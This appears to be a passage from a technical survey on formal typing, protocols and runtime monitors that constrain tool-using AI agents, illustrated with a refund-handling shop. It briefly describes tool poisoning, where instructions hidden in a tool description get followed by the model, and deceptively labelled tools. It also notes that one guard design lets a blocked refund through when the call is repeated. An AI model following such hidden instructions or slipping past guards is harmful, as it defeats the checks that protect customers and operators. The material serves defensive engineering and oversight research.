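If the customer says no, a token reaches the end place while another is still in `card`. The workflow has finished with a task still running, and no later step can remove the extra token. The net breaks the first two conditions, although every step can happen.

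The repair makes "no" put its token in a new place, `refused`, and adds a step that takes tokens from `refused` and `method` and puts one in `end`. The tokens can now be in only eight arrangements. The net can finish from all eight, and it is sound.

It also breaks rule (b), which requires a refund to come immediately after the customer's yes. If the customer says yes before the agent reads the payment method, the refund comes after the reading instead. The net would also be sound if the designer had mistakenly attached the refund to the customer's "no". Soundness catches structural faults in a workflow but doesn't check whether the workflow does what the designer intended. Concordat's conditions on protocols are close to soundness for a workflow that does one thing at a time, so they have the same limit.

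The check is still worth running because people draw broken workflows. Mendling, Moser and colleagues (2006), in *Faulty EPCs in the SAP Reference Model*, found errors in at least 34 of more than 600 process models that the software company SAP published as a reference. Parallel steps can greatly increase the number of arrangements to check, but Fahland, Favre and colleagues (2009), in *Instantaneous Soundness Checking of Industrial Business Process Models*, checked 735 industrial models in a few milliseconds each.

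### Listing paths or listing constraints

Workflow nets and BPEL are imperative: the designer draws the permitted paths, and the engine allows nothing else. Pesic, Schonenberg and van der Aalst (2007), in *DECLARE*, proposed the opposite for work that varies from case to case. In Declare, the designer lists constraints, and the engine allows everything they don't forbid. Three of the shop's rules fit its templates:

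| Rule | Declare constraint | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | precedence(look up, read order) | No reading before the first lookup |
| (b) | chain precedence(yes, refund) | A yes comes immediately before every refund |
| (e) | response(open case, close case) | A closing follows every opening |

Rule (a) needs a second precedence constraint, for refunds. The basic templates don't refer to data, so they can't express rules (c) and (d), and the last constraint allows a single closing to count for two open cases.

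Declare is much more permissive than a fixed script. The script "look up, read order, confirm, refund" allows one sequence of four calls, while rules (a) and (b) allow 48. An agent following the script couldn't ask a confused customer a second time.

But people find constraints hard to read. In an experiment reported in *Imperative versus Declarative Process Modeling Languages* (Pichler, Weber and colleagues, 2011), participants understood imperative models better, even on tasks that should have favoured declarative ones. *Understanding Declare Models* (Haisjackl and colleagues, 2016) found that most readers could handle single constraints but struggled with combinations. In *Declarative Modeling* (Reijers, Slaats and Stahl, 2013), practitioners were open to mixing the two styles rather than switching completely. These studies measured understanding and opinion, so they don't show how much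 flexibility workers gained.

For agents, the more important difference is how each approach treats actions the designer forgot. If the shop adds a tool that pays goodwill credits, Declare allows it at any time until somebody writes a constraint, while an imperative protocol forbids it until somebody adds it to a path. Since a model may try anything, the shop should forbid tools that move money by default, but it could allow tools that only read.

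### Monitoring agents before language models

Software agents also had typed protocols before language models. They exchanged messages in languages such as FIPA ACL. *A Technical Taxonomy of LLM Agent Communication Protocols* (Sander, Gidey and colleagues, 2026) explains that each FIPA ACL message follows a formal structure with fields for the sender, receiver and content. Jason is a platform for programming such agents with goals and plans, and JADE is a Java framework for them.

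Ancona, Drossopoulou and Mascardi (2012), in *Automatic Generation of Self-Monitoring MASs from Multiparty Global Session Types in Jason*, used session types to check Jason agents as they ran. Given a global session type and a set of existing agents, their method adds a monitor agent that checks each message against the type. They gave protocols that repeat forever a finite description by storing the type as a Prolog term that contains itself. They tested the method on an example with loops, choices and parallel branches, and intended it mainly for testing agents.

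Briola, Mascardi and Ancona extended the approach to JADE and divided the work among several monitors, each watching a group of agents. They and Ferrando then built agents that take their behaviour from a protocol and can switch to another during a run. A refund agent built this way could switch to a stricter protocol when it detects signs of fraud.

In Lillis (2012), *Internalising Interaction Protocols as First-Class Programming Elements in Multi Agent Systems*, each agent uses finite-state machines to track its own conversations, each of which has two participants.

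All this work checked the messages agents sent one another, in languages designed for the purpose. A tool-using model sends most of its messages to tools, so what a checker can determine in advance depends on the tools' own descriptions.

### What the Model Context Protocol types

Many agents now reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP). *The 2026-07-28 Specification* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026) reports nearly half a billion monthly downloads of MCP's main software libraries. *Tools* (Model Context Protocol, 2026), part of the July revision, lets a server declare an output schema for a tool in addition to its input schema. Structured results must then conform to the output schema, and clients should check that they do.

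Since July, schemas can use every keyword of the JSON Schema standard, as Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) records. This lets a schema relate one argument to another. For example, the shop could require an approval number for large refunds:

```json
"if":   {"properties": {"amount": {"exclusiveMinimum": 500}}},
"then": {"required": ["approval_id"]}
```

The schema can require the number, but it can't check that a supervisor issued it.

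A tool can also have four hints about its behaviour. In a blog post on these annotations, the Model Context Protocol (2026) maintainers list their defaults:

| Hint | What it describes | Value if absent |
|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool changes nothing | false |
| `destructiveHint` | Its changes may destroy something rather than only add | true |
| `idempotentHint` | Repeating a call with the same arguments is safe | false |
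| `openWorldHint` | It deals with outside parties or content | true |

The hints amount to a small effect system with cautious defaults, since a client should assume the worst about an unlabelled tool. But a server can label a tool read-only and have it delete files, so clients must not rely on hints from untrusted servers. Even hints set in good faith might mislead the shop. A refund destroys no data, so the refund tool's developer could reasonably set `destructiveHint` to false, although the shop can't easily get the money back.

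The maintainers also warn that a tool's risk depends on the other tools in the session. This applies to rule (d), that order data never leaves the company. A client could block tools marked open-world once the agent has read private data, but no current hint marks data as private. GitHub and OpenAI have co-written a draft proposal to add labels for trust and sensitivity.

### A protocol without sessions

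The July revision of MCP removed sessions. A server that keeps state between calls, such as an open support case, returns an identifier, and the model includes it in later calls. BPEL and Jolie work similarly, but their programs declare which message fields identify the conversation. MCP treats the identifier as an ordinary string, so the schema may accept a customer number where the tool expects a case number. By contrast, all the agent-to-agent protocols that Sander and colleagues classified keep session state.

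The list of tools is also not allowed to change as a side effect of earlier calls, so an MCP server can't reveal the refund tool only after a confirmation, as Concordat does. The harness can still hide the tool from the model, or the server can always offer it and refuse calls made before the confirmation. The list is allowed to depend on the caller's credentials, so a shop could also issue a new credential after each confirmation, though this would be cumbersome.

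Within a single call, however, MCP now has something close to a session type. Every result is labelled either `complete` or `input_required`. With the second label, the server asks for more information, and the client repeats the call with the answers. If we leave out errors, the client's side is:

```
Call  = !Arguments. Reply
Reply = &{ complete:       ?Result. end,
           input_required: ?Questions. !(Arguments, Answers). Reply }
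```

This suits rule (b). When the model calls `refund`, the server can respond with the question "Refund 60 to card 7?" and pay only if the repeated call contains a yes. The question and the payment then belong to one call, and the model doesn't have to report the customer's answer. The server still has to check that the amount hasn't changed between the two requests, and the client has to ask the customer rather than let the model answer.

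If the connection drops before a response is complete, the client must resend the request with a new identifier. If the request was for a refund, the first one may already have gone through, so the server needs something other than the identifier to recognize the repeat, such as a single-use confirmation number.

Delimarsky and Soria Parra (2026), in *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP*, plan two releases a year, so these details may soon change.

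### Schlapbach's four gaps

Schlapbach (2026), in *Formal Semantics for Agentic Tool Protocols*, compares MCP with Schema-Guided Dialogue (SGD), an earlier research framework in which a dialogue model reads descriptions of services it wasn't trained on. SGD describes an action by its name, purpose, required and optional inputs, and a flag that marks it as a transaction requiring the user's approval. Schlapbach models both systems in the π-calculus, a notation for processes that exchange messages, and translates SGD actions into MCP tools. The translation loses the flag, so it can't be reversed. From this and similar losses, Schlapbach concludes that MCP lacks four things, but the specification already has parts of three:

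| Missing, according to Schlapbach | What MCP has | What it still lacks |
|---|---|---|
| A flag for transactions | `readOnlyHint` and `destructiveHint` | A guarantee that the hints are true |
| Structured recovery from errors | Error messages for the model, `idempotentHint` | A list of possible errors and remedies |
| Dependencies between tools | Nothing | Any way to declare them |
| A formal protocol for human approval | Questions to the user during a call | A duty to ask, and a rule about who must answer |

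The hints date from March 2025. Schlapbach cites the November revision, Model Context Protocol (2025), which includes tool annotations, but leaves them out of the model of a tool. Setting `readOnlyHint` to the opposite of SGD's flag would let the translation preserve the flag exactly. MCP can therefore express this information, but a client may not be able to trust it.

The fourth gap is more substantial. *Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols* (Kang and Diponegoro, 2026) argues that asking the user for input during a call differs from referring a decision, depending on its risk, to someone with authority. For the shop, this is the difference between asking the customer and asking a supervisor. The third gap matters most for rules (a) and (b), which concern the order of calls.

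Schlapbach's extension, MCP+, adds this information to each tool. `read_order` could declare that it requires `lookup`. This is the same as Declare's precedence constraint, and it enforces rule (a). Any tool that writes or deletes must wait for approval between the call and its execution. Each approval therefore belongs to one call, which covers most of rule (b). These additions are sensible, but MCP+ doesn't specify how a client could verify what a server declares about itself.

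### Proofs that don't hold

Schlapbach's main theorem is that every SGD action and its MCP translation are strongly bisimilar. Two processes are strongly bisimilar if each can match every step of the other with one corresponding step, and the processes they become can do the same. In Schlapbach's own rules, MCP takes an extra step:

| | SGD | MCP |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | Intent | Tool |
| After the request | Execute | Validate |
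| Next possible step | execute | check the arguments (silent) |

After the request, SGD can execute immediately, but MCP must first check the arguments. Neither process can match the other's next step, so they aren't strongly bisimilar. This difference is missing from the proof because the proof combines MCP's two steps into one.

Weak bisimulation, which ignores silent steps, would solve this problem, but SGD and MCP would still check inputs differently. Schlapbach's SGD rule checks only that the required inputs are present, while the MCP schema also checks their types and permitted values. If a user asks to fly from an airport that isn't on the permitted list, SGD goes ahead and MCP reports an error. The rules could be changed to make the checks identical, but the equivalence still couldn't show that both systems ask for approval before a refund, because approval isn't a visible action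 in the model.

The theorem that MCP+ and SGD are fully equivalent also fails, because MCP+ distinguishes tools that write from tools that delete, while SGD has one flag for both. A tool marked `delete` in MCP+ becomes a transaction in SGD, then becomes `write` when converted back.

Another theorem is meant to rule out tool poisoning, an attack that hides instructions in a tool's description. The proof relies on the description having the type of text, which an agent can't execute. This stops the agent from running the description as code, but the attack works because the model reads the description and may follow it. The main proofs clearly need the check Schlapbach suggests, which is to formalize them in a proof assistant to expose any remaining gaps.

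### What a checker found in 835 configurations

Many developers define agents in configuration files that name a model, a prompt, a list of tools and a limit on steps. *λ_A* (Liu, 2026) translates such files into a typed lambda calculus. A model call has the type Str → Str, and an agent's loop becomes a function that can call itself at most n times. Liu proved type safety in the proof assistant Coq and derived 26 rules for a checker that warns, for example, if an agent has no way to stop.

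The checker reported at least one error in 786 of 835 configurations from GitHub (94.1%). A reported error doesn't always mean that the agent is broken. More than half of the files came from CrewAI, a framework where developers define tools in Python code, so the configuration file alone is incomplete by design. Liu inspected 50 reported errors from other frameworks and found that 27 were real. In the other 23, the code or an environment variable supplied the missing part.

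When the checker also read the Python code, it reported only one false error in that sample and none in a larger sample of 175. The second result is weaker evidence because Liu relied on general knowledge of CrewAI instead of inspecting each CrewAI file.

The findings about endless loops are more useful. Of the 483 configurations without a tool for stopping, 300 used frameworks that end the run themselves and 95 had a step limit. The other 88, about 11% of all the files, had no visible way to stop.

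Liu also claims that an agent with a limit of n steps repeats its loop at most n times, provided that every model and tool call returns. That is true of ordinary agent loops, which continue once per step. But the type system also accepts a loop that calls itself twice per step. With a limit of 20, such a loop could run 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 times, and its cost could far exceed what Liu's formula predicts. A linear type would restore the limit by allowing only one such call.

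None of this checks the order of tool calls. In λ_A, an agent that issues a refund before asking the customer can have the same type as one that asks first. Liu outlines a future version with effects, but it gives every tool the same effect, `io`, so it couldn't distinguish a refund from a lookup.

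## How expressive can a protocol type be before checking breaks down?

A richer type can express more of the shop's rules, but there are fewer questions about it that an algorithm can always answer. The five formalisms below are ordered roughly by how much they can express.

| Formalism | A rule it can express | A rule it can't |
|---|---|---|
| Effect set | This program never sends email | Look up the customer before reading an order |
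| Finite-state protocol | Look up the customer first | Close as many cases as you opened, however many |
| Context-free session type | Close every nested case before stopping | Refund exactly the amount the customer approved |
| Refinement type (constraints on numbers) | Refund exactly the approved amount | Refund each order to the method that paid for it |
| First-order temporal rule over data | Refund each order to the method that paid for it | Send no email whose text depends on order data |

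Policies about effects are the easiest to check. In McCann's model, a policy tests the permissions for one request, and developers can combine policies with "and", "or" and "not". Evaluating a policy always ends in a yes or a no. But no policy of this kind can distinguish between two of McCann's test programs that start with the same kind of memory request, after which one halts and the other loops forever.

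A finite-state protocol can express order, but it can't count without limit. If an agent opens m cases in a row, the number of open cases ranges from 0 to m, which is m + 1 values. A protocol with only m states must use the same state for two of these values, so it will sometimes allow the agent to stop with cases still open or prevent it from stopping after it has closed them all.

Context-free session types remove this limit. Silva, Mordido and Vasconcelos (2023), in *Subtyping Context-Free Session Types*, explain that ordinary session types allow recursion only at the end of a type, which rules out protocols such as sending a tree over one channel. Context-free types add a semicolon that joins any two types in sequence. For nested cases, the shop could write:

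```
Start = ⊕{ open: Body; Start, stop:  end }
Body  = ⊕{ open: Body; Body,  close: skip }
```

Here `skip` means no action. After the agent opens two cases, the remaining type is `Body; Body; Start`, so the agent must close two cases before it can stop.

Refinement types add conditions on numbers, and first-order temporal rules add tables and references to individual orders. The formalisms don't form a strict hierarchy. For example, a two-state machine can require an even number of calls, which ordinary temporal logic can't do.

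### The weakest formalism for each rule

| Rule | Weakest formalism | What it misses | When a check is possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Look up the customer first | Finite-state protocol | Whether this customer owns the order | Before the run for a program, otherwise at each call |
| (b) Refund only right after a yes | Finite-state protocol | Whether the amounts match | Before the run for a program, otherwise at each call |
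| (c) Refund to the original method | First-order rule over data | Nothing, if the order database is correct | At the refund call |
| (d) Keep order data inside | Effect set, for a stricter rule | Nothing, but it also blocks harmless emails | Before the run for a program, otherwise at each call |
| (e) Close every case before stopping | Finite-state protocol for one case, first-order rule for any number | Whether the agent ever stops | Before the run for a program, otherwise when the model tries to stop |

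Once the harness has looked up the order's card, it can enforce rule (c) just by comparing against that value. None of the five formalisms can express the exact form of rule (d), because the rule compares two runs.

### Ten checks in any order

Suppose a large refund requires ten independent checks, such as identity, delivery and fraud, and the agent may do them in any order. A finite-state protocol has to record which checks are complete. Each check doubles the number of combinations, so the protocol needs 2¹⁰ = 1,024 states. With thirty checks it would need more than a billion.

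Declare, a workflow language that lists constraints instead of paths, needs only ten rules, each requiring one check to precede the refund. These rules are shorter than the protocol but no more expressive. *Conformance Checking of Mixed-paradigm Process Models* (2020) explains that regular expressions can state Declare's constraints, so finite-state machines capture them fully.

Each of the ten rules needs a machine with only two states, "done" and "not done". A monitor can run the ten machines side by side and store ten bits. The 1,024 states appear only when a checker combines the machines, which it may have to do to find contradictions. For example, if one rule puts the fraud check before the delivery check and another requires the reverse, each rule can be satisfied alone, but together they make the refund impossible.

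Session types can also be written compactly. *Session Type State Spaces Form Lattices* (2026) adds parallel branches, which would let the shop write one short branch per check. A branch with no actions left terminates only when the others have finished, which suits a refund that needs all ten checks. The state space is just as large as it would be without the shorter notation.

A check on finite protocols is at least guaranteed to end. When Sikaroudi's Concordat compares a subclass with m states to a parent with n states, it explores at most m × 2ⁿ pairs, and usually far fewer. Each pair consists of a subclass state and a set of parent states.

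### Rules that look forward

Temporal logic is also compact, but its formulas can grow far more when translated. *Solving MDPs with LTLf+ and PPLTL+ Temporal Objectives* (2025) gives the bounds for rules about finite traces. A deterministic automaton, which has exactly one next state for each event, can be doubly exponentially larger than the formula it is built from.

An example shows where the two exponentials come from. Suppose order numbers have n binary digits, the trace spells them out digit by digit, and the conversation ends with a single refund. The rule is that the agent must have read the refunded order earlier. A formula can compare the two numbers one digit at a time, so its length grows roughly with n². But the automaton doesn't know which order the refund will name, so it has to remember the whole set of orders the agent has read. There are 2ⁿ possible orders and therefore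 2^(2ⁿ) possible sets:

| Digits | Possible orders | Sets to distinguish |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 256 |
| 5 | 32 | about 4.3 billion |
| 10 | 1,024 | 2¹⁰²⁴ |

*Model Checking Strategies from Synthesis Over Finite Traces* (2023) proves that the doubly exponential increase is unavoidable when the formula must hold throughout a run, even if the automaton is nondeterministic, meaning that it can have several possible next states.

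Formulas that refer only to the past can express the same rules with a single exponential increase. Rule (b) is short in this form: if the agent issues a refund now, the customer said yes at the previous step. But the past-only version of the order-number rule must be exponentially long, because its automaton still needs all those states. The shop should therefore write its permission rules as past-only formulas where it can, and use a program that stores order numbers as data to compare them.

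### Comparing two protocols

When the shop replaces a tool server, it must check whether the new protocol is a subtype of the old one, meaning that the new protocol can safely replace the old. If communication is synchronous, so each message arrives as soon as it is sent, Gay and Hole's algorithm always gives the correct answer, because it compares pairs of states, one from each protocol, and there are finitely many pairs.

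In an asynchronous system, messages wait in queues, so a program can safely send some messages early. Bravetti, Carbone and Zavattaro (2016), in *Undecidability of Asynchronous Session Subtyping*, give the example of a drinks machine that receives one of two button presses and sends coffee in either case, so it can send the coffee first. Other researchers had conjectured that an algorithm could check asynchronous subtyping, which allows this reordering, but one published algorithm turned out to run forever on some inputs. Bravetti and colleagues proved that no algorithm can work for every pair of types, and Lange and Yoshida reached the same result independently.

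The difficulty already appears in a tiny case. Suppose the old protocol repeatedly receives two messages and then sends one, while the new one receives one and sends one. The new program always sends early, so the checker has to remember which messages the old protocol would still have to receive:

| Rounds completed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Messages still to receive | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

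The list keeps growing, so the checker never returns to a situation it has already examined. A person can see the pattern here and conclude that the new protocol is a subtype. But if the messages have different labels, the list can store information as a queue, with the new protocol removing labels from the front and the old one adding them at the back. A finite program with an unlimited queue can carry out any computation. For every such program and input, Bravetti and colleagues construct a pair of types where the first is a subtype of the second exactly when the program never accepts the input. An algorithm for subtyping could therefore decide whether any such program accepts its input, which no algorithm can do.

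Asynchronous session subtyping remains undecidable even if the new protocol may not add or remove choices, as Bravetti, Carbone and Zavattaro showed in *On the Boundary between Decidability and Undecidability of Asynchronous Session Subtyping* (2017). If the refund agent waits for each result before making its next call, the shop can avoid this problem by using the synchronous check.

Context-free types raise a similar problem. An algorithm can determine whether two of them are equivalent, and *Simple grammar bisimilarity, with an application to session type equivalence* (Poças, Silva and Vasconcelos, 2024) presents the first that runs in polynomial time. But Padovani proved that subtyping is undecidable. The shop could therefore confirm that a server's nested protocol is unchanged, but it couldn't always determine whether a changed one is compatible. Silva and colleagues developed an algorithm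 that never approves an incompatible type but can't settle every case. The shop could also limit nesting to five levels, which would make the protocol finite.

### Numbers and tables

With refinements, even equivalence can become undecidable. Das and Pfenning (2020), in *Session Types with Arithmetic Refinements*, allow a type to carry numbers. In simplified notation, a type that counts open cases would be:

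```
Cases[k] = ⊕{ open:            Cases[k+1],
              close (if k > 0): Cases[k-1],
              stop  (if k = 0): end }
```

Das and Pfenning found that type equality is undecidable, even though the arithmetic in the types is decidable. Two counters that a program can increase, decrease and test for zero are enough to carry out any computation. For any such program, Das and Pfenning construct two types that simulate it step by step and are equal exactly when it runs forever. An algorithm that decided type equality would therefore also solve the halting problem, which is impossible. Their own language uses an incomplete equality algorithm, which they report works well in practice.

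Constraints on the values inside messages are easier to check. Das and Pfenning cite LiquidPi, which refines only basic data such as integers and has decidable subtyping. Requiring a refund to equal the approved amount is a constraint of this kind, whereas counting cases in the protocol itself is harder to check.

These results limit what a compiler can determine about all possible runs, but a monitor that follows one run can store k and test it when the agent tries to stop.

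But monitoring also becomes difficult if the monitor has to look ahead. *Monitoring Data-aware Temporal Properties (Extended Version)* (Gianola, Montali and Winkler, 2026) describes an agent that watches a stream of concert tickets and must always keep the cheapest. If its user also requires it to end up with ticket 123, which costs 100, the agent can't satisfy both requirements once it has found a ticket for 95. A monitor that examines only past steps might not detect this until the end, while an anticipatory monitor detects it immediately. The monitor MENTOR also looks ahead, blocking any call that would make a later violation unavoidable.

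*Linear Temporal Logic Modulo Theories over Finite Traces (Extended Version)* (Geatti, Gianola and Gigante, 2022) presents a procedure that finds a run satisfying such a rule if one exists, but may search forever if none does. This is a problem for a guard, which must block a call exactly when no legal continuation exists. A guard can refuse the call after a time limit, but it will then refuse some legal calls.

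Restricting the rules can restore a guaranteed answer. Felli, Montali and colleagues (2022) proved in *Monitoring Arithmetic Temporal Properties on Finite Traces* that anticipatory monitoring with arithmetic is undecidable in general, but decidable if rules never compare values from different steps. This restriction would exclude a rule about the running total of refunds. Gianola and colleagues identified further decidable classes that combine arithmetic with a read-only database. The read-only assumption fits rule (c) as long as nobody changes an order's payment method during the conversation.

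### One protocol for each order

The three-state machine for rules (a) and (b) assumes a single customer with a single order. If the customer has two orders, a machine that ignores order numbers makes two kinds of mistake:

| Events so far | Next call | Without order numbers | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent flags W1 for fraud, and the customer approves a refund for W2 | Refund W2 | Blocked, because of the flag on W1 | Allowed |
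| The customer approves a refund for W1 | Refund W2 | Allowed, because of the yes for W1 | Blocked |

Anand and colleagues describe both mistakes for travel bookings. Their manual requires a distance check before any booking and forbids flights on short routes. If the monitor ignored the route, a check for Toronto to Chicago would also permit a booking from Toronto to Montreal, and one short route would forbid flights on every route. In Concordat's airline protocol, a yes to one change likewise unlocked the others.

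A single state machine covering ten orders, with three states per order, would need 3¹⁰ = 59,049 combined states, and the developer doesn't know the order numbers in advance. In *Semantics and Algorithms for Parametric Monitoring*, Roşu and Chen (2011) instead run a separate copy of a small monitor for each binding, meaning each combination of concrete parameter values. They divide the trace into slices and send each event to the copies it concerns. A lookup that names only the customer goes to the copies for all that customer's orders, while a refund goes to one copy. Typestate is the special case with one parameter, the object itself.

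Slicing changes the meaning of "immediately", though. Suppose the customer approves a refund for W2, and the agent reads W1 before refunding W2. The slice for W2 contains only the approval and the refund, so its monitor can't detect the read between them. To enforce rule (b), the shop needs the original machine for the whole conversation as well as a monitor for each order.

Some rules don't fit into slices, because Roşu and Chen allow parameters only at the outermost level. Suppose two different supervisors must approve each large refund. A monitor for each order receives both approvals but can't check whether they came from the same person, while one for each order and supervisor receives only that supervisor's approvals. The rule needs a first-order condition stating that there are two different supervisors who both approved the refund.

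### Tools that appear during a run

All these formalisms assume a known set of tools. Kamath and colleagues, for example, define an agent's tools as a fixed, finite set. But tools can appear at run time, according to *Subscriptions*, a page of Model Context Protocol documentation for servers that offer tools to agents. If the shop's server adds `goodwill_credit`, which pays a customer 50, a protocol written before the change has no transition for it.

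The safest default the harness could give an unknown tool is to assume it has every effect, including reading orders, paying money and sending email. The shop's rules would then allow a call to the tool only immediately after a customer says yes, and only if the agent hadn't yet read an order. This default would block most useful tools, and many tools would need it. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) found that only 325 of 1,856 tools (17.5%) had annotations about their behaviour.

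The server could supply the type instead, but its label may be false. The Model Context Protocol maintainers distinguish hints from contracts and say that if safety depends on a label being true, the runtime or the authorization system has to enforce it. *Attested Tool-Server Admission* (2026) describes a system that verifies a signed clearance for each server and limits the server to a list of permitted tools. This establishes who vouches for the server, but `goodwill_credit` stays unavailable until somebody adds it to the list. In *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (2026), each tool has a certificate with its declared side effects and a fingerprint of its code. The harness recomputes the fingerprint before every call and stops if the code has changed. This prevents a tool from changing unnoticed after approval, but the original declaration could still be wrong, and a remote server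 may not reveal its code.

Re-checking the protocol whenever the tool list changes would catch new tools. Model Context Protocol (2026) lets clients ask for notices of such changes and requires servers to state how long a tool list remains fresh. A client never receives notices sent while it was disconnected, so it has to fetch the list again when it reconnects.

A tool can also change while its list entry stays the same. *ProbeID* (2026) repeated identical calls to tools on 16 servers for up to 77 days. Seven tools' responses changed although the servers' recorded versions did not, and an automatic check based on the responses caught only three of them. A different response may not mean a different effect, since one of the seven was a recommendation tool. But a harness that re-checks only when the list changes would miss all seven.

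The three approaches work better together if the protocol refers to effects instead of tool names. The shop could require the state Confirmed for any tool that pays money. `goodwill_credit` would start out labelled with every effect, and its label would shrink to {pay} once someone the shop trusts had reviewed it. The same rule would then apply to it as to `refund`, without anyone rewriting the protocol.

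## Do typed action vocabularies make agents less useful?

Typing an agent's actions can make the agent less useful in two ways. The type's author may not foresee every legitimate sequence of actions, so the harness blocks work the shop would have wanted. The model may also do worse in an unfamiliar format, such as Scala code or a tool list that changes from turn to turn.

The first cost has a simple measure. If A is the set of acceptable traces and L is the set that the type allows, the over-restriction is the share of acceptable traces that the type rejects:

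|A \ L| / |A|

Rule (b) allows a refund only immediately after the customer's yes. Suppose the shop's staff sometimes reread the order between the yes and the payment, to make sure nobody has changed it, and the shop approves of this. The three-state machine rejects it, because reading an order leads from Confirmed back to Known. We can count the acceptable sequences by adding a fourth state, which a read reaches from Confirmed and which still allows a refund:

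| Calls made | Sequences the type allows | Sequences the shop accepts | Over-restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48 | 49 | 2% |
| 6 | 517 | 553 | 7% |
| 10 | 61,440 | 72,333 | 15% |

With four calls, the only sequence lost is look up, confirm, read, refund. Longer conversations have more places where the excluded pattern can occur. These counts give every sequence equal weight, but a shop would want to weight each one by how often it happens.

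The harm also depends on whether another legal route exists. An agent that has reread the order can ask the customer again and then pay, which takes one extra message. A customer whose card account has closed is worse off, because rule (c) allows refunds only to the original payment method. If this happens in three of 200 refund conversations, the over-restriction rate is only 1.5%, but those three customers can't get their money from the agent.

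### Task success in four systems

The table shows how many percentage points task success changed when researchers added TACIT's typed Scala interface, Concordat's protocol, the Agent-C monitor, or the MENTOR monitor.

| System | Test | Change | Must a success also follow the rules? |
|---|---|---|---|
| TACIT | Customer service, three models | +0.8 to +3.7 | No |
| | Software issues, one model | −1.7 | No |
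| Concordat | Airline, Claude Haiku 5.5 | −5.5 | No |
| | Airline, gpt-4.1 | +4.0 | No |
| Agent-C | Customer service, three open models | +18.5 to +35.3 | Yes |
| | Customer service, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 | +1.5 to +4.8 | Yes |
| MENTOR, prompt shield | Four MANTRA domains, two commercial models | +3 to +27 | Yes |
| | Banking and healthcare, four open models | +5 to +85 | Yes |

All the large gains come from tests that give no credit for finishing a task while breaking the policy. Kamath and colleagues report that Sonnet without a guard completed 76.5% of retail tasks within the policy and broke the policy in another 7.0%. It may have finished some, all or none of that 7.0%, so its total completion rate was between 76.5% and 83.5%. Agent-C's 80.5% is within this range, so the guard may have raised or lowered the number of customers who got what they asked for. For the open model Qwen3-32B,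 the same calculation gives a range from 25.5% to 87.8%.

Where success doesn't depend on the rules, the changes are small and go in both directions. These agents most likely finish about as many tasks as before and break fewer rules.

However, the tests could hardly have detected over-restriction. The benchmark's written policy determines which runs count as compliant, and the researchers derived their rules from the same policy or manual. If the policy doesn't cover the case of the closed card, a refund to another account counts as a violation. MENTOR's ordering rules block a call only when it would leave no compliant way to finish, so they exclude nothing the formal rules permit. Any over-restriction by these ordering rules has to come from the manual, its translation into logic or a misreading of the facts during the run.

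### Fewer tools, or the right tool?

One possible reason for the gains is that a typed agent has fewer options to choose from. The experiments in *ToolChoiceConfusion* tested this with four models, 102 calendar, email and file tasks, and 100 simulated tools. Only the rule for choosing which tools to show varied:

| Tools shown at each step | Average number | Tasks completed | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|
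| All | 100 | 83% | 24,569 |
| Ten best keyword matches | 10 | 72% | 5,039 |
| Five best keyword matches | 5 | 61% | 4,407 |
| All whose required facts are known | 5.7 | 65% | 4,354 |
| All on a shortest path to the goal | 1.9 | 99% | 2,555 |
| Only the next one on that path | 1 | 99% | 2,405 |

So a shorter list doesn't help by itself. Keyword matching can leave out the tool the agent needs. The fourth row is more surprising, because the correct next tool is always one whose required facts are known. One task was to move a dentist appointment to 4 PM, which requires finding the event and then updating it. At the first step, the update tool is hidden because the agent doesn't yet have the event's identifier. A model that can see a tool for creating events but not one for updating them may create a second appointment. This should concern designers of protocols like Concordat's, which also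 hide tools until they become legal.

In the last two rows, the filter makes most of the choices. It uses the goal and the requirements and effects of every tool, so it can compute the next step itself, and a model shown only one tool has little left to choose. Each task also has a single intended sequence, so the benchmark can't measure how many other acceptable sequences the filter excludes. Weaker models gained the most. Claude 3.5 Haiku went from 48% with all tools to 94% with one, while Claude Sonnet 4 completed every task with all 100 tools available. *ToolMenuBench*, by the same researchers, adds more kinds of misleading tools and covers seven models, whose average rose from 32.1% to 85.7%.

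The length of a tool list can also vary with the difficulty of the request. *How Many Tools Should an LLM Agent See?* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6 picked the right tool 93.1% of the time from such lists and 87.1% from fixed lists of five. The difference was larger, 76.8% against 60.9%, when the right tool was on the list but not at the top.

### Typed results, errors and advice

TACIT's gains can't come from having fewer operations to choose from, because its agents had the same operations in Scala as in the ordinary interface. Odersky and colleagues credit the compiler's error messages and the use of structured results instead of raw JSON. Structured results are a plausible cause, but error messages are a weaker candidate because fewer than 8% of snippets failed to compile, and many of those failures were Scala mistakes that an agent making JSON calls could not have made. The Scala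 agents could also combine several operations in one program. Nobody can tell which of these features mattered without a test that changes them one at a time.

For monitors, there is better evidence that the response to a violation affects how useful the agent is. Kamath and colleagues compared Agent-C's two ways of retrying a rejected call on a small open model, Qwen3-8B. The agent completed 42.1% of retail tasks when Agent-C regenerated only the faulty part of the call, and 36.5% when Agent-C prompted the model again from the beginning. On airline tasks, the figures were 39.3% and 36.7%. Regenerating only the faulty part also roughly halved the number of output tokens.

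Elkoussy and Perez (2026), in *AgentLTL*, compared two responses on seven models. AgentLTL is a language for rules about traces, based on temporal logic, and it also turns those rules into a score. Each rule i has a weight wᵢ, and a trace scores

C = 1 − (total weight of the broken rules) / (total weight of all rules)

If the shop gave rule (b) a weight of 2 and rules (a) and (e) a weight of 1 each, a trace that broke only rule (b) would score 1 − 2/4 = 0.5.

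The milder guard blocked a bad call and returned a warning, but let the call through if the model repeated it unchanged. This raised the average scores of five models. DeepSeek-V4-Flash gained the most, rising from 0.60 to 0.87. Two models that already scored well without a guard did slightly worse. The stricter guard ended the run after repeated violations of the same rule. DeepSeek-V4-Flash fell to 0.53 under this guard, and Kimi-K2.6 fell from 0.83 to 0.72, because the models had no chance to recover. Elkoussy and Perez add that stopping mid-procedure can itself do harm, such as by leaving a transaction half finished.

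The comparison suggests that a guard should keep refusing the bad call but let the run continue, as MENTOR does. The milder guard wouldn't suit the shop, because an agent could get its refund through by requesting it twice.

### How much agent work goes through narrow tools?

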